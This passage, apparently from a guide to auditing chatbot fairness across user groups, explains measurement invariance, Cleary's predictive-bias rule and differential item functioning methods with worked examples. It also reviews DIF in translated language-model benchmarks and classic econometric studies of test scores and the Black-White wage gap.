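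If reliability differs between groups, the discrepancy also depends on the score. Sočan reanalysed a survey of psychological resilience in which people with more education scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher than people with less. The score's reliability was 0.79 for the more educated group and 0.84 for the less educated group. At the same score, someone with more education was likely to be more resilient than someone with less if the score was below about 33 out of 40, and less resilient if it was above 33. An auditor could therefore find an interaction between group and score even if group membership had no direct effect on anyone's answers.

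Now suppose that the adjusted gap in the example is exactly zero. One possible reason is that the score understates group B's capability by 0.15 standard deviations. The measured difference is then 0.75, and

adjusted gap = 6 − 8 × 0.75 = 0

Two errors have cancelled out. Random error made the slope too small, and bias against group B made the difference in scores too large. Correcting only the slope gives 6 − 10 × 0.75 = −1.5, which would mean that group B gets answers 1.5 points better than equally capable users in group A. An auditor should then suspect the score, but the model might really give group B answers that are 1.2 points better at equal capability, or a rater might overrate group B's answers by that much.

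The warning applies only when the estimated gap is zero and its confidence interval is narrow. A study would need about 1,300 users per group for its 95% interval to exclude a gap of 1.2 points.

### When an audit does not meet the assumptions

Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, sets out the assumptions behind the one-factor version of Millsap's result. A single trait underlies both the score and the outcome, and both rise linearly with it. Among users with the same level of the trait, errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome. For an invariant score to give equal slopes, the trait must also have the same variance within each group. Under these conditions, the theorems in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) imply that the group with more of the trait, group A in the example, also has the higher regression line.

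Chatbot audits may well fail the first assumption. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with an AI are distinct traits. Suppose a quiz measures only the ability to solve problems alone, but the quality of the chatbot's answers also depends on how patiently users explain what they want. If group B is more patient, and this improves the answers it gets by 1.2 points on average, the adjusted gap will be zero even if the quiz is unbiased. The zero gap is then no reason to suspect the quiz, but it still isn't evidence that group membership has no effect.

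Prompt ratings can violate the assumption about errors. Suppose an average writer produces an unusually clear prompt by luck. If the auditor rates the same prompt that the model answers, that luck raises both the rating and the answer's quality. Only the rater's mistakes about that prompt then count as random error in predicting the answer's quality. Having several people rate the same prompt therefore measures the relevant reliability, which may be much higher than the reliability of one prompt as a measure of the writer's skill.

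With one score and one outcome, it is hard to tell from the data whether the score is biased. Olivera Aguilar simulated scores that exaggerated the difference between two groups, then fitted a model that assumed no bias. Even with samples of 20,000, the usual test of fit rejected this model only about 5% of the time, as often as when there was no bias. The score's estimated error variance did give a clue, because it was often negative, which is impossible for a true variance. This happened 92% of the time in samples of 1,000 with the smallest bias, and less than 1% of the time without bias. Adding a second score also made the test of fit better at detecting the bias.

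Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, reach the similar but broader conclusion that studies relying only on observed measures generally cannot determine whether measurement bias is present. An auditor therefore needs a test with several parts, or outside evidence about what the score measures.

### Cleary's rule

Under an older definition of bias, the auditor's zero would be evidence that the score is unbiased. In 1968 T. A. Cleary, who studied how well tests predicted the college grades of Black and White students, proposed that a test is unbiased if the regression of the outcome on its scores is the same for every group. This rule is still influential. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, by Aguinis and Culpepper, cites the 2014 edition of the main American testing standards, under which differences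 between groups' regressions can indicate predictive bias.

Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, criticizes psychologists for treating equal regressions as evidence that a test measures every group the same way. His examples include Herrnstein and Murray, who inferred racial differences in intelligence from IQ scores without testing measurement invariance, and Hunter and Schmidt, who concluded that the issue of test bias is "scientifically dead" because studies rarely find unequal regressions. Millsap's result suggests instead that if the groups really differ in the trait, equal regressions are a reason to examine the test more closely.

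Cleary's rule still has a good defence. An admissions officer sees applicants' scores, not their traits, and has to make the same prediction for everyone with the same score. If that prediction is too high for one group and too low for another, it unfairly favours the first group over the second. People can also check the rule without assuming anything about unobserved traits. The officer cannot learn from measurement invariance alone how well the predictions turn out, and Michael Kane, in a reply to Borsboom, says that anyone who wants to use scores for prediction would be wise to check.

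Defenders can also point to evidence that the errors are small. Dahlke and Sackett conclude that tests usually predict slightly better results for minority groups than those groups achieve. Aguinis and Culpepper disagree. They compared 29,734 Black students with 304,372 White students in 247 college intakes, and in every intake the best-fitting model gave the two groups different slopes and intercepts. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a difference can improve a model's fit without being large. Aguinis and Culpepper also show algebraically that random error alone can produce differences in intercepts, as it produces the 1.2 points here.

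Borsboom and colleagues give three reasons to prefer measurement invariance as the definition of an unbiased test. First, a test-maker could satisfy Cleary's rule by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group, which is how the extra 0.15 standard deviations produced a zero above. Second, the verdict depends on which outcome the researcher chooses and when she measures it. Third, the verdict can change if she reverses the regression. With the unbiased score in the example, group B gets answers 1.2 points worse than group A at equal scores, so the score seems to overrate group B. But if the auditor predicts scores from answer quality, group B scores about 0.4 standard deviations lower than group A at equal quality, so the same score seems to underrate group B.

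The definition an auditor needs depends on her claim. Cleary's rule is suitable if a company only wants to use a quiz score to predict how good the model's answers to a user will be. It is not enough to support the claim that equally capable users get equally good answers, because that requires the score to represent capability equally well in both groups.

Measurement invariance does not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose the company offers advanced features to everyone who scores above group A's average, intending to reach users whose true capability is above it. With the unbiased score in the example, it would reach 85% of the capable users in group A but 81% of those in group B. Among the users it selected, 85% of those in group A would be capable, compared with 75% of those in group B. Borsboom and colleagues show that such conflicts arise generally when groups differ in the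 trait. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct some errors in the original results and extend them to more kinds of distribution. They also note that computer scientists have since found related conflicts between fairness measures for algorithms.

### When another model marks the answers

An answer's quality score is also a measurement, so it needs the same checks. Equally good answers should have the same distribution of scores in every user group.

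It can be hard to tell whether a model's marks meet this requirement. In Gayed's study of essay marking, the model gave writers with European first languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more than writers with East Asian first languages whose essays were in the same human band. This gap could reflect bias, or the first group's essays could be better within each band. The formula for random error suggests how large a difference in writing quality could produce the gap without bias. If the human bands had a reliability of 0.6 and the model's marks were accurate, the average difference between the groups within a band would be 0.4 times their overall difference. The writers with European first languages would then have to be about 0.5 to 0.8 points better overall, which is possible but sizeable on a scale that goes up to 5.

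An auditor can avoid this difficulty by comparing averages, because random errors in human marks average out. She has people mark a random sample of answers from each group without telling them who asked, then subtracts the human mark from the model's mark for each answer. If the average difference is 1 point in group A and 3 points in group B, the model's marks favor group B by 2 points relative to the human marks.

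This comparison requires the model and the human markers to use the scale in the same way. If the model rarely gives very high or very low marks, it may reduce a 6-point gap between groups to 3 points. The auditor would then think it favours group B, when it raises the marks of weak answers from anyone. She can check for this by plotting the model's marks against the human ones within each group.

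Human markers can also be biased, so their agreement with the model does not prove that either is fair. If the markers give separate marks for accuracy, completeness and tone, the auditor can treat these as parts of a test and use them as a further check. If the three have similar loadings and group B is 2 points behind on accuracy and completeness but 6 points behind on tone, she should look closely at how the markers judge tone.

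### Tests that the model itself takes

When the prior-capability score is the model's own result on a benchmark, the groups are often languages. An invariant benchmark gives the same score in French and English to a model that is equally capable in both. Translation errors like those that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* examines can break this invariance by lowering the model's French score even when its capability is the same, which amounts to a lower intercept for French.

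Exams and intelligence tests designed for people need further checks before an auditor can use them in this way. Even if such a test measures several groups of people alike, it may not measure language models in the same way. The factor model relies on patterns among the parts of the test, such as a tendency for people with large vocabularies to do well at verbal reasoning, and these patterns may differ in language models. A language model may also have seen some of the questions during training, and could then get the same total as a person without having the same abilities.

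Testing for invariance between people and models would require results from many different models. The seven in *DEPART* would be far too few, and several versions of one model would add little independent information. An auditor who needs a baseline would usually do better to measure the model's accuracy on a sample of the tasks that each group brings, using questions that speakers of each language have checked.

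## Testing single items and tasks for group differences

Two of the RAKIT's 12 subtests accounted for most of the error that Wicherts and Dolan found. An auditor can narrow the search further to single questions, or items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another at the same level of the latent trait.

DIF is different from a plain difference in success rates. If group B is less skilled on average, fewer of its members will get most questions right, even when every question is fair. An item can also have DIF when the groups do equally well on it. In *Different Kinds of DIF*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) imagine a psychologist who measures height with a questionnaire that includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height, because she compares herself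 with other women and he compares himself with other men. But women are shorter on average, so about equal shares of women and men may agree.

### Three methods

Suppose a quiz on writing prompts includes a question with the phrase "a ballpark figure", and the auditor suspects that the question is unfair to group B. She has answers from 200 users in each group and sorts the users into three bands by total quiz score.

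| Score band | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 12 | 68 |
| Middle | 40 | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| High | 60 | 20 | 24 | 16 |

Overall, 55% of group A and 32% of group B answered correctly. Part of this 23-point gap exists because more of group B is in the low band. If group B's users had done as well as group A's users in the same band, 90 of them (20 + 40 + 30), or 45%, would have answered correctly. The difference in scores therefore accounts for 10 points, and the other 13 are DIF. Testing organisations call this calculation standardization.

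The Mantel-Haenszel method makes the same comparison with odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the middle band, the odds are 40/40 = 1 for group A and 28/52 = 0.54 for group B, a ratio of 1.86. To combine the bands, the auditor multiplies A's right answers by B's wrong ones in each band, divides by the number of users in the band, and adds up the results. She then does the same with B's right answers and A's wrong ones:

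first sum = 10 × 68/120 + 40 × 52/160 + 60 × 16/120 = 26.7

second sum = 12 × 30/120 + 28 × 40/160 + 24 × 20/120 = 14

odds ratio = 26.7/14 = 1.90

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, group A users have nearly twice the odds of a right answer as group B users with similar scores.

Testing organisations usually convert the ratio to another scale, which Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give as

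MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.644 = −1.51

DIF is negligible if this figure is smaller than 1 in absolute size or not significantly different from zero. It is large if the figure is at least 1.5 in absolute size and significantly greater than 1. Otherwise, it is intermediate. The standard error is about 0.53, so the DIF is intermediate because it is significantly different from zero but not significantly greater than 1. With the same percentages and 600 users per group, it would count as large.

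Logistic regression, the second method, uses each user's score instead of bands:

ln(odds of a right answer) = a + b × score + g × B + d × (B × score)

If g is nonzero and d is zero, the question is harder or easier for group B by the same amount at every score, which is called uniform DIF. If d is nonzero, the amount changes with the score. In the example, the odds ratio is between 1.86 and 2 in every band, so d would be close to zero and g close to −0.64. The interaction term d matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel in a Mantel-Haenszel ratio, as opposite gaps can in a group term. If group B had half of group A's odds at low scores and twice its odds at high scores, the combined ratio could be about 1.

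The third method comes from item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer from the latent trait:

ln(odds of a right answer) = discrimination × (skill − difficulty)

An item's difficulty is the skill level at which half of users get it right, and its discrimination is how sharply the odds of a right answer rise with skill. If the ballpark question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 logits (units of log odds) in group A and 0.64 logits in group B, a user with a skill of 0 has a 50% chance of getting it right in group A and a 35% chance in group B. To test for DIF, the researcher fits the model once with the same item values for both groups and once with separate values, then checks whether the second version fits clearly better.

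### Why matching on the total score is circular

All three methods need to match people on skill. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) points out that the best available measure of the skill is often the same test that contains the item. This does little harm if one question in twenty is unfair, but if every question is unfair to a group by the same amount, the auditor will find no DIF.

Suppose every question on the quiz is 0.4 logits harder for group B than for equally skilled users in group A, because the whole quiz is in English. The table gives the chance of a correct answer to an easy question (difficulty −1 in group A) and a hard one (difficulty 1), both with a discrimination of 1.

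| User | True skill | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Group B | 0 | 65% | 20% |
| Group A | −0.4 | 65% | 20% |

The group B user is as skilled as the first group A user but performs exactly like the less skilled one. An auditor who matches users on total score therefore compares group B with less skilled members of group A. If all the questions have the same discrimination, every odds ratio will be 1, apart from chance variation.

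If skill has a standard deviation of 1 logit within each group, the quiz understates group B's skill by 0.4 standard deviations, the same error as in the hidden-penalty case. The auditor would have cleared every question and then used the total to explain away a real gap. A larger sample would not help, because the same answers fit more than one estimate of group skill. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows that subtracting a constant from a group's skill and making every item correspondingly easier for that group leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

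Researchers get around this by choosing anchor items, which they assume to be equally difficult for equally skilled people in both groups. The results then depend on which items they choose. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are fair and the other two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If a researcher uses the last item as the anchor, it looks fair by definition, while the three fair items look 0.8 logits too hard for that group and the fourth looks 0.2 too hard. The group's estimated average skill also rises by 0.8 logits. This model fits the data as well as the correct one.

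Researchers can use the data to choose anchors through a procedure called purification, in which they remove items that show DIF from the matching score, test again, and repeat until the set stops changing. But *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that results can be misleading if even one anchor has DIF, and that automatic anchor selection by penalized regression assumes that many items are fair. For example, suppose eight of ten questions are 0.5 logits too hard for group B. Matching on the total score removes the average bias of about 0.4 logits, so the eight unfair questions look only slightly too hard, while the two fair ones look about 0.4 logits too easy. Purification will then probably remove the two fair questions.

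The auditor should therefore choose anchors for reasons that don't depend on the answers, such as how little English a question requires. Wallin and Huang also recommend repeating the analysis with different plausible anchors. If the list of flagged questions changes a lot, the auditor should say so.

The matching score can also be too broad. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of prompts that test whether language models refuse harmful requests. When models were matched on their overall tendency to refuse, some prompts showed DIF between the two developers. Most of these prompts no longer showed DIF when models were matched on narrower scores, such as refusals within one area of harm. The overall score may mix several tendencies. But the developers may also really differ in particular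 areas, and matching on the score for an area would hide such a difference. Stewart and colleagues could not rule out this second explanation, and they caution that they had few models, many of them related.

### Translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) is the largest recent study of DIF in benchmarks for language models. Its test-takers are models and its groups are languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave 102 models 250 mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, and gave 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from medicine to business, in English and six other languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

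A question that fewer models get right in Swahili than in English does not necessarily have differential item functioning (DIF), because the models may be less capable in Swahili overall. Dhar and colleagues therefore took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages and used them as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining question had shifted. The mathematics benchmark had 63 anchors, which left 187 questions to test.

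| | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with significant DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in either direction | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

These shifts are large. Across both benchmarks, they correspond to an average change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, and about 38 points for questions with significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge benchmark and raises the average there considerably, since the five other languages all had rates between 21% and 27%. In mathematics, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest rate.

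The percentages cover only the non-anchor questions, which were already less stable. If none of the mathematics anchors had DIF, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 36%. As is usual with anchors, they also cannot reveal an effect that is the same for all of them. If translation into Swahili made every anchor harder by the same amount, their ranking would not change, and the analysis would attribute the lower scores to the models' lower ability in Swahili.

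Dhar and colleagues conclude that translators could in principle fix the problem by retranslating or removing particular questions. That is reasonable if the translations are at fault, but the models may instead have trouble with some Swahili words that a Swahili speaker would find clear. In that case, the questions show a real weakness in the models.

None of these percentages measures how often a question would be unfair to people. They matter most to an auditor who uses the model's own score in each language as the measure of prior capability, because uneven translation can distort that score. The method also applies to a quiz that the auditor translates for users. A translator's approval doesn't guarantee that a question is equally difficult in both versions.

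### What DIF leaves open

Maeda and Lu looked for the causes of DIF in the wording of 42,180 questions from American school tests in English and mathematics. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its text for eight pairs of groups, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. The text explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys but only 4% between Native American and White students, a comparison with far less data.

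Some of the words could suggest bias, such as the names John and Karen, which tended to appear in questions that favoured White students. But many, such as "summarize" and "equation", belonged to the subjects that the tests were meant to cover. Words linked to questions that favoured girls often came from writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Those boys must then do better on other questions, but the writing questions get flagged because there are fewer of them. Removing these questions would not make the test fairer if schools want to know how well children write.

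The links between words and DIF are also only correlations. Maeda and Lu explain that the phrase "read the following story" might predict DIF because one group is better at reading stories. In that case, deleting the phrase would not remove the DIF.

Test-makers sometimes keep an item with DIF on purpose. Burton and Burton give the example of the College Board's science tests, where some questions require mathematics that can be especially hard for women and some minority students, who on average take fewer advanced mathematics courses. The College Board avoids such questions where it can but uses them when the science requires it. Even if a question belongs on the test, its DIF may have a demographic cause in unequal schooling.

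Removing every item flagged as biased can make a test's total score more biased. *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) compares five analyses of the same data from the English and Spanish versions of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. The analyses gave the same result for only 9 of the 21 items, classifying five as fair and four as biased. Three of the four biased items were easier for English speakers. The fourth required patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", which is easier to say in its Spanish version. The biases nearly cancelled out across the whole test, so the total score was almost unbiased. Removing the four items could therefore bias the total against one of the groups.

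Borsboom adds that with enough data, researchers would probably find statistically significant DIF in every item, since no question is exactly equally hard for two groups. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance how much DIF matters, just as she would set bounds for an equivalence test.

### The dispute over the SAT

The best-known argument about DIF concerns the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and began with Freedle's *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003). Freedle found that among students with the same total score, White students did better on some of the easier questions and Black students did better on some of the hardest. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary, he argued that easy questions use everyday expressions that White students pick up at home, while students are more likely to have to study the harder words. He proposed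 an additional score based only on the harder half of the questions.

Freedle had worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, and its researchers rejected his analysis. *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) reported DIF results inconsistent with his. The main objection, explained in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010), is that Freedle divided the number of right answers by the number of students who attempted each question, leaving out those who skipped it. Suppose 40% of each of two groups answer a late question correctly, but everyone in the first group attempts it and only half of the second group does. Freedle's method gives 40% for the first group and 80% for the second, although they did equally well. Dorans found that the large differences on the harder half shrank greatly once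 he counted everyone. The harder half was also less reliable for Black students (0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easier half).

Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated the analysis with newer data from California and tried to address some of ETS's criticisms. They again found that verbal questions functioned differently for Black and White students, but found no such pattern for Latino students or in mathematics. In one sample from 1999, the correlation between how easy a question was and how much it favoured Black students was −0.41, so easier questions tended to favour White students.

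Dorans pointed out that the correlation was only −0.14 in a second sample, which had answered the same questions with the sections in a different order. Such figures are unstable because the 1999 data included just 900 Black students. He reported a correlation of −0.18 using the complete national data for that edition, with 28,753 Black and 227,931 White students. For an edition from 1994, the correlation was −0.02.

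The −0.18 is not quite comparable with the figures from California. Dorans measured how easy a question was by the share of Black students who got it right, while Santelices and Wilson used the share of all students. By their measure, the correlation in Dorans's table is −0.29, about halfway between their two results. Dorans says he never disputed that the correlation exists. His stronger argument is that the DIF itself was small. No question in the 1999 edition was more than 9 percentage points harder or 6 points easier for Black students than for White students with the same score. ETS had already screened the questions for DIF, and across six editions that year it classed 452 of 468 verbal questions as having negligible DIF.

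On this evidence, Freedle seems to have been right that a pattern existed in at least some editions, but wrong about how much it affected scores. Small DIF cannot show that the verbal section as a whole was fair, however. Both sides matched students on their total scores, so DIF against Black students on some questions had to come with DIF in their favour on others. For example, Santelices and Wilson found no DIF in the mathematics section, yet a later analysis by Culpepper and colleagues found that its scores understated Black students. Dorans himself calls DIF the wrong tool for judging how colleges use the scores, and prefers Cleary's rule, which also has problems.

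### Treating tasks as items in a user audit

An auditor can apply the same methods to the chatbot's performance. She can give every user the same 20 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or working out a loan payment, and let them write their own prompts. Logs of ordinary conversations are not well suited to this, because users choose their own tasks. Each of the 20 tasks is an item, and the user gets it right if the chatbot's answer solves the problem. If raters mark the answers from 0 to 100, she can fit the usual linear regression separately for each task.

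If she matches users on how many of the 20 tasks they solved, she will learn which tasks are unusually hard for group B, but she will miss any disadvantage that affects all the tasks equally. If she matches them on a separate test of skill, she can still detect a general disadvantage, provided the test is fair. This second analysis is the audit's regression done task by task. It can show that an adjusted gap of zero is the average of ten tasks on which group B is 6 points behind and ten on which it is 6 points ahead. Random error in the skill test may leave a small gap on every task, so she should pay most attention to tasks whose gaps differ most from the rest.

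Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people per group for each item, and they dropped items with fewer than 100 in either group. Dorans considers 700 to 900 Black students too few for the SAT, partly because the verbal section has nearly 100 possible scores and few students share any one of them. Broad bands like those in the ballpark example reduce this problem but match users less closely. With score distributions like those in that example, an auditor would need about 430 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting DIF of 1 on the MH D-DIF scale, the threshold for intermediate DIF.

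That figure is for a single task. If she tests 20 fair tasks at the 5% level, she will get one false alarm on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study by the testing company ACT, makes the same point about tests in which only about 5% of items get flagged. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the requirement to about 830 users per group. She would need fewer users if she grouped the tasks in advance, for example into those that need formal English and those that don't, and tested each set as a whole.

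When a task shows DIF, the auditor should read the conversations. Users in group B may have misunderstood the instructions, the chatbot may have misread their prompts, or the raters may have disliked the tone of the answers. She might also record behaviour such as the time users spent on each prompt, and find that the DIF disappears among users who spent the same time. Wallin and Huang warn against concluding that the behaviour caused the DIF. For example, group B's users may have taken longer because they were writing in a second language.

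## Three cases in which a test score explained a gap

Economists and education researchers were controlling for test scores long before anyone audited a language model. In some of their best-known results, as in the auditor's, a gap between groups shrinks, disappears or reverses once the regression includes the score. The conclusions they could draw depended largely on when people took the test and what it measured.

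### The Black-White wage gap

*The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (Neal and Johnson, 1996) used a survey of 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. In 1980 more than 90% of them took the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers reading, vocabulary, arithmetic and mathematics. Neal and Johnson wanted to know how much of the racial gap in adult wages reflected skills that people had or lacked when they started work, so they kept only people who were 18 or younger when they took the test. Fewer than 1% of these had enrolled in college and most had not worked full-time, so discrimination by colleges or employers could not have affected their scores directly.

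The outcome was the logarithm of hourly wages in 1990 and 1991, when these people were 26 to 29. The table compares Black workers' wages with those of White workers of the same age.

| Control for skill | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.244 (22% lower) | −0.185 (17% lower) |
| Years of schooling | −0.196 (18% lower) | −0.155 (14% lower) |
| AFQT score | −0.072 (7% lower) | +0.035 (4% higher, not significant) |

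The arithmetic is the same as in the hypothetical audit. Black men scored about one standard deviation lower than White men on average, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with log wages about 0.17 higher, so the score accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.244 gap in log wages.

Neal and Johnson chose not to control for occupation, work experience or college education. If employers discriminate, Black workers may end up with worse jobs and less experience, and controlling for these would hide part of the discrimination. June O'Neill had earlier analysed the same survey, controlling for the AFQT, schooling, potential experience and region, and found that Black men earned about 4% to 10% less than White men. The gap disappeared when O'Neill added industry, occupation and actual work experience. Neal and Johnson think such results may understate discrimination. They wanted to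 measure the total effect of race on wages after the age of 18, among people who had the same skills at that age.

They also needed the test to be fair, and their evidence for this came from a study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Department of Defense. The study compared recruits' AFQT scores with their performance in 23 military jobs. The researchers watched recruits do the work instead of asking supervisors for ratings, which might be biased. They divided the job of a Marine rifleman into 15 tasks, for example, and marked each small step as done or not done. Roughly the same regression line predicted performance for Black and White recruits, although the scores slightly overpredicted Black recruits' performance.

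This is evidence of predictive invariance, not measurement invariance, although the small discrepancy is in the direction that random error in a fair test would produce. A more serious limitation is that the military had used the test to choose these recruits, so they may not be typical of everyone who took it.

Another problem with the wage data is that they cover only people with jobs. About 91% of the Black men had worked recently, compared with 97.5% of the White men, and those without work would probably have earned little. Neal and Johnson assigned them a wage of one cent an hour and compared medians instead of averages. This works if the missing men would all have earned less than the median for men with similar scores. With this method, the gap was −0.352 without the test score and −0.134 with it, so Black men at the median still earned about 13% less than White men with the same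 score. An auditor has a similar problem if dissatisfied users abandon a chatbot, because the remaining logs will mostly come from people it served well.

The results for women are the closest to the auditor's zero, but they are less reliable than the results for men. Neal and Johnson suspected that the Black women who had jobs were unusually skilled, so they put most weight on the results for men. Neal later concluded that regressions like these understate the wage gap between Black and White women because they ignore differences between the two groups in which women have jobs.

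Neal and Johnson thought that most of the wage gap reflected a difference in skills, but they did not conclude that the gap had no racial cause. They found some evidence of current discrimination, and they also asked where the difference in skills came from. Black men scored 1.03 standard deviations lower than White men on the test. The difference fell to 0.57 after controls for parents' education and occupation, number of siblings and reading material at home. In the half of the sample with data on schools, it was 0.42 after further controls for school characteristics.

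They also estimated how much schooling raises scores, using the fact that children born late in the year often start school a year later. An extra year raised men's scores by 0.22 standard deviations and women's by 0.25, so the racial difference in scores was about as large as the effect of four years of secondary school. Neal and Johnson therefore treat the AFQT as a measure of what people have learned. They say that past and current discrimination against Black families affects what parents can invest in their children, and they recommend research on the obstacles Black children face in acquiring skills. In the audit's terms, the score is a mediator between race and wages.

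### More schooling at the same test score

Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, start from a fact that Neal and Johnson had noted but not emphasized. Black Americans in the survey had less schooling than White Americans on average, but more than White Americans with the same AFQT score, by about 1.2 years for men and 1.3 years for women. If employers pay more for workers with more education, Black men should earn more than White men with the same score, but they earned less.

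Lang and Manove repeated the wage regressions with data from 1996 to 2000. These are the results for men in the younger cohort that Neal and Johnson used.

| Controls | Black-White gap in log wages |
|---|---|
| None | −0.36 (30% lower) |
| Schooling | −0.29 (25% lower) |
| AFQT score | −0.11 (10% lower) |
| AFQT score and schooling | −0.16 (15% lower) |

Controlling for schooling as well as the test score makes the wage gap larger. Each additional year of schooling was associated with log wages 0.06 higher, and Black men in this cohort had about one more year of schooling than White men with the same score. The regression that controls only for the test score omits this difference in schooling, so it understates the gap by about 0.06 in log wages.

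One of Neal and Johnson's two objections to controlling for schooling was that discrimination may affect how long people stay in education. Lang and Manove reply that this objection would hold if discrimination made Black students leave early, but Black students in these data stayed longer. They suggest that employers find it harder to judge the ability of Black applicants, perhaps because those applicants have fewer contacts to vouch for them. Employers would therefore rely more on educational qualifications, and Black students would respond by getting more.

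This explanation predicts that the extra schooling should be greatest at middling levels of ability, because highly educated workers can easily show their ability and the least able have little reason to get more schooling as a signal. The pattern for men fits this well. The difference peaks at about 1.3 years near the average score and vanishes about two standard deviations below the average and 1.7 above it. But among women, the difference persists even at very high scores.

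Neal and Johnson's second objection was that years of schooling are a noisy measure of skill and may overstate what Black students learned, since many attended worse schools. Lang and Manove tested this by adding data on teachers, libraries, dropout rates and other features of schools. Doing so hardly changed the schooling difference or the wage gap, though these may be poor measures of school quality. When Neal and Johnson added schooling to their own regressions, the gap for men was between −0.054 and −0.093, about the same as without it. They had used wages from earlier in these men's careers, when the extra schooling came to only about half a year.

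Lang and Manove's explanation doesn't account for everything either. It implies that Black men should earn more than White men with the same score, unless the last year or so of education adds nothing to what workers can do, and Lang and Manove find that assumption too extreme. They think Black men's earnings could fall short of this prediction because of discrimination or because something is missing from the data.

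In their simplest example, which is the most useful one for an auditor, employers pay every Black worker as if she had one year less education than she has. Black students respond by staying in education for roughly one more year. Black and White workers of equal ability then earn equal wages, so a regression that controls for ability finds no gap, even though employers are discriminating and the measure of ability is perfect.

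The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose that, for the same effort, users in group B get answers 4 points worse than equally skilled users in group A. If group B's users rewrite their prompts until the answers are good enough, the final answers may be equally good in both groups. The adjusted gap would then be zero, even though group B's users had spent more time rewriting prompts.

### Expected discrimination

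A test taken before people start work can still reflect discrimination at work if they expect it. Black teenagers who think employers will not reward their skills have less reason to acquire them. Neal and Johnson checked this by comparing how much wages rose with AFQT scores in each group. An additional standard deviation was associated with an increase of about 0.21 in log wages for Black men and 0.18 for White men, and the difference was not statistically significant. Black teenagers who correctly foresaw these rewards would have had as much reason as White teenagers to acquire skills.

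But the teenagers tested in 1980 may have expected lower returns on their skills than they later got. A study of men drafted during the Korean War had found that test scores raised earnings much less for Black men in 1964, and many of the teenagers' parents had worked in that labour market. Neal and Johnson say that they cannot settle the question with their data. Lang and Manove add that equal returns do not prove equal opportunities. If people keep acquiring skills until the next one is no longer worth the effort, a group that gets less for its effort will stop sooner, but it may well get returns similar to the other group's on the skills it has.

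In *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003) found racial differences in test scores as early as ages one and two, though not always among girls. At five and six, the average Black boy was almost 18 percentile points behind the average White boy in mathematics. Children this young cannot be investing less in their skills because they expect employers to discriminate, but Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge that the children's parents could be.

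Carneiro and colleagues also looked at surveys of how much education parents and children expected the children to get. At 16 and 17, Black and White families were equally optimistic. For children of 14 and under, Black families expected less, which could have reduced their investment in skills at an age when it matters. The researchers caution that these answers are hard to interpret, because expectations did not predict well what the children later did, and low expectations might reflect how a child was doing at school as well as fear of discrimination.

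On the whole, this evidence makes it unlikely that expected discrimination explains most of the difference in scores. It does not show that the difference has no demographic cause, because a difference that exists at age two could easily come from the effects of discrimination on the child's parents.

Carneiro and colleagues also question whether the AFQT is a "premarket" measure. Even in the younger cohort, people had completed different amounts of schooling by the day of the test, and schooling raises scores. In their version of the regression, the unadjusted score accounts for 76% of the wage gap between Black and White men in 1990, but the score adjusted for schooling at the time of the test accounts for only about half. Which figure is better depends on why Black students had less schooling by then. The adjustment removes an effect of discrimination from the score if they had left school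 because they expected employers to discriminate, but it removes a real difference in skill if they had fallen behind for other reasons. Carneiro and colleagues think their adjustment probably goes too far, because much of the gap in schooling also appears early.

### Special education in American schools

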